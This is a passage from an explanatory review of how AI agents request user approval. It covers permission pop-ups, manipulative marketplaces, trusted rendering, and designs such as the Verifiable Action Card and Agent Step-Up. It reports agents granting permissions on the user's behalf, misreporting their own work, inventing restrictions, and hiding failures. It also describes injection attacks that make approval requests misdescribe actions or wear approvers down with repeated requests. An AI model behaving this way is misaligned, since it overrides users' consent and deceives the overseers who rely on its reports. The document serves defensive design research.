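| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 18.2% | 95.5% | 92.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 74.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 67.6% | 34.9% |

The added sentence helped every model, but GPT-5 also began refusing most of the permissions it needed. A stricter, four-step instruction cut unneeded grants almost to zero but also reduced needed ones to between 16% and 53%.

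The app named on the pop-up also made a large difference. During a calendar task, the agents granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the calendar app requested it, but never when a music app made the same request. That could be sensible, since a music app has little to do with a calendar. But the task could also make an odd request look normal. In one pop-up, the calendar app requested the user's contacts in order to share playlists. The agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task.

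The pop-ups were artificial and covered only five apps, so these percentages don't predict what happens on a real phone. But they show that an agent can answer an approval request meant for the user and carry on, instead of passing it on.

### Options that disappear before the user is asked

Even an agent that always asks before buying something has to choose what to ask about. If it has considered only three of 2,000 laptops, it will ask the user to approve one of those three, and the user can only accept, refuse or start again.

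Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested in *CAVEAT* how online shops can influence an agent's choice of product. They built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents tasks in which exactly one product was best for the user. Each marketplace had a plain version and one with eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, preselected extras and fees that appear late. The products, prices and facts were the same in both. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the plain version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques.

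In one of the smaller tests, the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the search results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 trials but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. In a harder test with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 50 trials when the sales techniques were on, and it stopped on the first page every time.

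These agents bought without asking. If they had asked, "Buy this laptop for $899?" could have been accurate but left out the better laptop on page 40. The marketplace would have slanted the request by influencing the agent's choice, even if trusted code had written the request from the exact purchase details. Having a separate program write the confirmation, as *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) does, therefore wouldn't remove this slant.

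The 17.3% comes from a stress test that used all eight techniques at once. Sponsored listings alone lowered one model's success rate from 100% to 63.3%. In the general shopping tasks with every technique on, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased how often it chose the best product from 51.7% to 90.0%.

Users don't seem to consider options the agent leaves out. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, several people who supervised an agent looked only at the product it had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied 48 people reviewing an agent's data analysis and found that they rarely thought of approaches the agent hadn't taken. They were less likely to rely on the agent uncritically when the interface showed some alternatives.

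### Whether people notice a deceptive agent

Researchers have shown that hostile content read by an agent can make its approval requests misdescribe the actions to be approved. Protection then depends partly on the user noticing that something is wrong.

*Are You Sure?* tested this with 303 people, who each completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and only 2.7% could also describe what had gone wrong. The 2.7% is the better measure of how many understood the deception, because the 8.6% would include someone who thought a cover letter read oddly but didn't realise that anyone had tampered with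 the agent.

| Warning | Noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. It raised the share who noticed something from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel-planning task. Warnings could also backfire. People who missed the deception often said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

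The exact percentages are doubtful. The paper gives group sizes of about 100 each in one place and of 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so the 8.6% may be a share of tasks instead of people. Every task contained a deception, so the study can't show how often the warnings made people suspicious of an honest agent. A real product could show the interrupting alert only if it could detect suspicious output.

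Participants were judging the agent's work, not answering approval requests. People might notice more when a request tells them they have a decision to make, though they might notice less if they have already answered dozens that day.

### How often this happens in use

Most of the figures above come from tests that researchers designed to cause failures. A test marketplace that uses every sales technique at once can show that an agent can be steered, but it can't show how many real purchases go wrong.

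Chu's study had no attacker, so its figures are closer to a base rate. Depending on the model, 0.1% or 1.3% of summaries on new tasks contained a false approval, and 1.2% or 2.4% contained an invented restriction. These are probably underestimates, since the reviewers read only summaries that a simple program had flagged. But the models were small and the tasks artificial. Chu also cites figures from OpenAI, which flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for instructions to hide failures and invent missing data. Those summaries came from training, and OpenAI says it later reduced the rate.

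The best evidence from ordinary users is in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorted agent failures that users had reported and found that the agent had misreported what it did in 10.3% of them. In one case, a user discovered that an agent hadn't updated a file it claimed to have updated. The figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport per task, and it leaves out false reports that users never discovered. It also covers what agents said after acting, whereas an approval request comes before the action.

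The host application already has both the model's description of an action and the exact call it is about to run, so a vendor could take a random sample and count how often the two disagree. Finding slanted requests would be harder, because someone would also have to compare each request with what the user originally asked for and the options the agent left out.

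## Designs that take the wording away from the agent

The host application could write the approval request from the call itself, instead of comparing the agent's description with the exact call. Digital signatures raise a similar problem, because someone who signs a contract on a screen relies on the software to show the same document that it signs. Security researchers call this requirement "what you see is what you sign". *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system that would sign a document only if the signer can see it and consents.

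In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of the file, only one of several possible ways to display them. They would instead require that the signer and anyone who later checks the signature see content with the same meaning. An agent's tool call is also data that some program has to turn into words. Cryptocurrency wallets approve every transaction with a signature, and *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) proposes a prototype for making those signatures understandable.

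### The European payment rule

People in the EU often approve online payments with a code, such as a one-time password. Because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) ties each code to the amount and payee of a single payment, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* calls this dynamic linking. The payment provider must also make the payer aware of the amount and payee, and protect the displayed details from tampering.

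A thief who gets a code for a €50 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €5,000 elsewhere. But when a user approves an agent's use of a tool, or approves a whole session, the approval isn't tied to a specific amount and recipient.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes that the rule leaves the technical solution open. Even the rule's two fields need interpretation. In the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, someone asked whether the code could cover only part of the payee's identifier. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. According to another question submitted to the EBA, one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Users are unlikely to check them all, even if the bank displays them accurately.

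A new Payment Services Regulation may settle whether an agent's purchases need this kind of approval. Shops can sometimes charge a customer without fresh approval if the shop initiates the payment (a merchant-initiated transaction, or MIT). Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that this exception won't cover a purchase the customer asked an agent to make, because the customer triggered it. A standing mandate that the customer gives directly to the shop could still qualify. Berryman works in payment authentication, and this is his own reading of the text.

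The European Parliament and the EU Council reached a deal on payment services reform in November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament still has to vote.

### Composing and binding a request, step by step

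Trusted rendering means trusted code writes the approval request from the pending action. Effect binding means the approval is valid only for that exact action. Both need a program that sits between the agent and its tools and that the agent can't change. *Approve What, Exactly?* calls this program a gateway and runs it on a separate machine.

In the lease example, the gateway first captures the pending action by holding the agent's `send_email` call before anything leaves the tenant's computer. The gateway then has both addresses, the text and the attachment, whatever the agent has told the tenant. This works only if the agent has no other way to send email, so only the gateway can have the mail password.

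Next, the gateway puts the call into a standard form, because the same email can be written as data in many ways. It changes addresses to lower case, replaces the file name with a full path and rejects any field the tool's definition doesn't list. It then computes *h* = *H*(*C*(*a*)), where *a* is the call, *C* puts it into the standard form and *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of an address changes the fingerprint. For the lease, the standard form should also include a fingerprint of the PDF, since someone could replace the file without changing its name.

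The gateway then composes the request from the standard form, using a fixed template. If the agent has supplied an explanation, the gateway puts it in a separate area and labels it as untrusted. The tenant might see this:

```
SEND EMAIL to 2 recipients
  To:          "j.okafor@example.com"
  Copy to:     "office@example.org"  (first email to this address)
  Subject:     "Signed lease"
  Body:        "Please find the signed lease attached."
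  Attachment:  /home/tenant/lease_final_signed.pdf

The agent wrote this request, and it was not checked: "Your lease is ready to go! Shall I send it to your landlord now, so that you can keep your move-in date?"

[ Don't send ]    [ Send ]
```

The second address now appears even though the agent's message leaves it out. The move-in date is still there, but the tenant can see who brought it up. The gateway's own records show that the tenant has never written to the office, but not that page three contains bank details.

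Finally, the gateway runs only what the tenant approved. It stores the call with its fingerprint, and if the tenant says yes, it sends the stored email once. If the tenant refuses and the agent returns with an email to the landlord alone, that email has a new fingerprint and needs its own approval. If the agent adds the office back after that approval, the fingerprints won't match and the gateway won't send the email.

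Many libraries for building agents lack this last step. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested whether eight approval mechanisms in such libraries bind the user's approval to the action that runs. Three ran only what the user had approved, one did so in part, and in the other four the action could still change after approval. All the libraries that pass structured calls leave the developer to write the approval request. Google's payment protocol for agents and a Microsoft design already bind approvals well.

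### The Verifiable Action Card

In September 2026, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, applied both ideas to a browser operated by an agent. Their design has five components:

- Text from a web page carries a mark that separates it from the user's instruction.
- Before an action that may be hard to reverse, trusted code reads the real destination, recipient, amount and file from the page's form. It ignores the label on the button.
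- The browser shows these details in its own frame, which the page can't alter, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button.
- Fixed rules mark the action as elevated risk if the user's instruction doesn't mention the outside recipient or the amount, or didn't call for an action of this kind at all.
- As the action goes out, the browser compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if either has changed.

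The researchers tested the card on 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks. In one attack, a button labelled "Save draft" transferred money.

| What happened before the action | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval request | 78% | 80% |
| Request worded from the page's button label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The card barely reduced the number of completed tasks. Without it, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's introduction gives the lower end as 80%, but its results table shows 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper wrongly counts among five "open-weight" models. The 100% figure comes from a model with only seven trials, and two other models had 18 and 20.

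The approver was a script that refused every action marked as elevated risk and approved the rest. The 0% therefore shows that the marking rules and the final check on the outgoing action together stopped every attack the agents attempted. In one attack, the page changed the recipient after the approval, and only the final check stopped it. The result would have been the same if the browser had blocked the marked actions itself, without showing anyone a card.

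The script followed a different rule for the request worded from the button label, refusing only if the request contained an alarming word, such as "delete", that was missing from the user's instruction. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to what each request displayed, but the change of rule could account for some of it.

The script would also reject the email sending the lease to the landlord. The tenant asked the agent to send it "to the landlord" without typing an address. The rules check whether the instruction contains the recipient's address or domain, so they would mark the landlord's address as elevated risk. The card blocked none of the legitimate tasks in the test, but the researchers had designed those tasks to have either no outside recipient or one that the user had named. The published pseudocode also stores only one recipient, so for an email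 with two addresses it would keep only the one it read last.

### Agent Step-Up

Agent Step-Up, the October 2026 design in *Approve What, Exactly?*, starts from the premise that an approval protects the user only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition. A request on the user's phone can fail the second if the agent worded it, because the user approves the agent's description, which may not match the action.

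In this design, the gateway sends the card to the user's phone, and the phone signs the action's fingerprint with a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the device. The researchers analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They assumed a hostile agent that chooses every call and every word of explanation. Tamarin proved that an action runs only if the user approved that action first, and that each approval works at most once.

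The first result rests on three assumptions:

- The user decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register the device that gives approvals.
- The page that shows the card is honest, since the phone signs the fingerprint without displaying it.

Without any one of these, Tamarin finds a way for an unapproved action to run.

#### Fifteen models as approvers

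The researchers also had 15 language models from nine vendors decide whether to approve requests. Of these requests, 23 were harmful and 11 were harmless but resembled the harmful ones.

| What the models saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless near misses refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card composed from the call | 98% | 16% |

Every model improved, and the weakest went from 13% to 90%. In 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, the model's stated reason was dummy text in the test materials, such as "report placeholder" where a message or file would be. The card displayed this text, but the agent's description didn't. Without those 88, the rate of mistaken refusals would be about 2%. A real lease email wouldn't contain dummy text, but a card that shows more also gives an approver more to object to.

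When the card was present, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The explanation mattered far more for a simulated approver programmed to believe the agent's text whenever it appeared. In a separate test, 54% of attacks got past this approver when it saw only the agent's description, and adding the card did not change that rate. With the card but no explanation, the rate fell to 5%.

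People could resemble either kind of approver. Many participants in Elbitar and colleagues' experiment thought a developer's explanation came from the operating system, so a small "untrusted" label on the agent's explanation may not be enough. Leaving the explanation out would be safer, but users wouldn't see the agent's reason even when it was a good one.

#### The second device and repeated requests

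Showing the same card on a phone instead of the user's own computer had no measurable benefit. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option. A close match was almost certain, because no test involved tampering with the computer's screen. The phone should help if someone does tamper with that screen, and its signature gives other people a record they can check.

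The agent could still get a harmful request approved by sending many requests. It got one past a simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials when the number of requests was limited, and in every trial when it wasn't. Accurate wording doesn't help much if the agent can keep asking until the approver makes a mistake.

### Why none of these tests measures attention

A proof can cover every possible sequence of messages, which no experiment can do. It is therefore good evidence that an approval for one email can't release another, as long as the real software matches the model. But the proof assumes that the user reads the right part of the card, so it can't show that users do.

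The browser benchmark tests whether working software recovers the true recipient and amount from a set of pages. Its results don't show how often the software would fail on other pages.

Simulated approvers show whether a request contains enough information for a reader who uses that information. The language models read the whole card each time and have no other work competing for their time. The researchers set how tired or careless the scripted approvers get. For example, they assumed that one would miss a change in the part of an email address before the "@" 20% of the time.

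Older research on banking suggests that people can do much worse. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) examined a simulated online bank that texted participants a code and the destination account number to confirm each payment. The researchers changed the destination of some payments, and the text message accurately showed the altered account number. Electronic Payments International's *SMS password secrity* reports that participants let the payment through in 21% of cases when at least five digits had changed, and in 61% when one had.

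No real money was at risk, and an email address is easier to recognise than an account number. Still, the message had the truthful display and single-payment code that these designs aim for, and many participants approved the wrong payment anyway. The ledger experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that stating the consequence plainly may help people notice, though it is uncertain how much.

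### Truthful requests can still steer

Suppose the gateway can choose between two titles for the lease request:

> Send signed lease to j.okafor@example.com and 1 other

> Send signed lease to office@example.org (new) and j.okafor@example.com

Both are true, and trusted code could produce either, but the second is much more likely to make the tenant stop. Trusted rendering moves the choice between them from the agent to whoever writes the template.

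The template's author also decides which fields to show. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a display limited to payee and amount, as in the European payment rule, let 20% of attacks past a simulated approver, compared with 6% for the full card. Those two fields suit a bank transfer but leave out the body of an email. Showing every field makes the request longer, so people take more time to read it and may stop reading it altogether.

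Labels involve a similar compromise. Agent Step-Up shows the agent's own field names with a fixed prefix, so the second address would appear beside `arg.cc`. This stops the agent from inventing a reassuring label, but the tenant has to know what "cc" means. "Copy to" is clearer, but someone has to write such translations for every tool.

The choice of buttons also matters. When the card offered "allow similar", the success rate of attacks that tried to reuse an earlier permission fell from 20% to 0% against a fairly attentive simulated approver, but rose from 30% to 70% against a careless one, whose single "yes" also covered the later actions. Irshad and colleagues made "Deny" the most prominent button, which nudges users towards refusal, though results from the cookie experiments differ on how much such highlighting affects choices.

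### Who could design the request

#### The agent's vendor

The vendor knows what its tools do and can correct a confusing label within days. It can also test two versions on real users, which outsiders can't. But it benefits when the agent stops less often to ask for approval, and it usually makes the agent whose actions the user is judging. Where the vendor supplies only a library, thousands of smaller developers write the wording instead, few of whom will have studied how people read approval requests.

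#### The operating system or browser

An operating system can show approval requests in an area of the screen that neither the agent nor a web page can write to, and make them look the same for every agent. Google's redesigned certificate warning is an encouraging precedent, since far more users heeded it than the old one.

The operating system often lacks the context to describe an action accurately, though. It may detect that data is going to a server, but not that the data is a lease. A uniform box also encourages users to click "yes" automatically, as Böhme and Köpsell found with familiar-looking dialogs. And the company that makes the operating system or browser may not be neutral. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models as well as Android and Chrome.

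#### A standards body

A shared standard could require every approval request for an email to list all recipients and attachments, and outsiders could test whether products comply. Irshad and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. It would require trusted code to compose every request from the real action and show it where a page can't interfere.

However, vendors tend to write such standards themselves and can leave the awkward parts unspecified. The passkey standard that Agent Step-Up uses specifies what the device signs but leaves the display to the web page. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature passes on whatever message the tool's server supplies. Companies can also ignore a standard.

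#### A regulator

A regulator can issue binding rules and fine companies that break them, as the French authority did over cookie banners. A regulator also doesn't have to design the whole screen. The payment rule specified two fields and what happens if they change, and left the rest to the banks.

Payments are unusually simple because nearly all of them have an amount and a payee. Agents also delete files, publish posts and change settings, and each of these needs different fields. Regulators can also disagree about defaults, as the Italian guidance on cookies showed, and a bad rule may last for years. Some are starting to plan rules for agents anyway. According to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The framework could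 extend to how agents ask for approval.

#### The user

Users know best what they care about. The tenant might want a warning whenever an email goes to someone they haven't named, while a sales manager would find those warnings unbearable.

But the experiments by Yan and by Li and colleagues suggest that people set useful rules mainly when they already know what to protect. Many users will never open the settings, so for them, whoever writes the default template still decides what the request shows and which answer is easiest.
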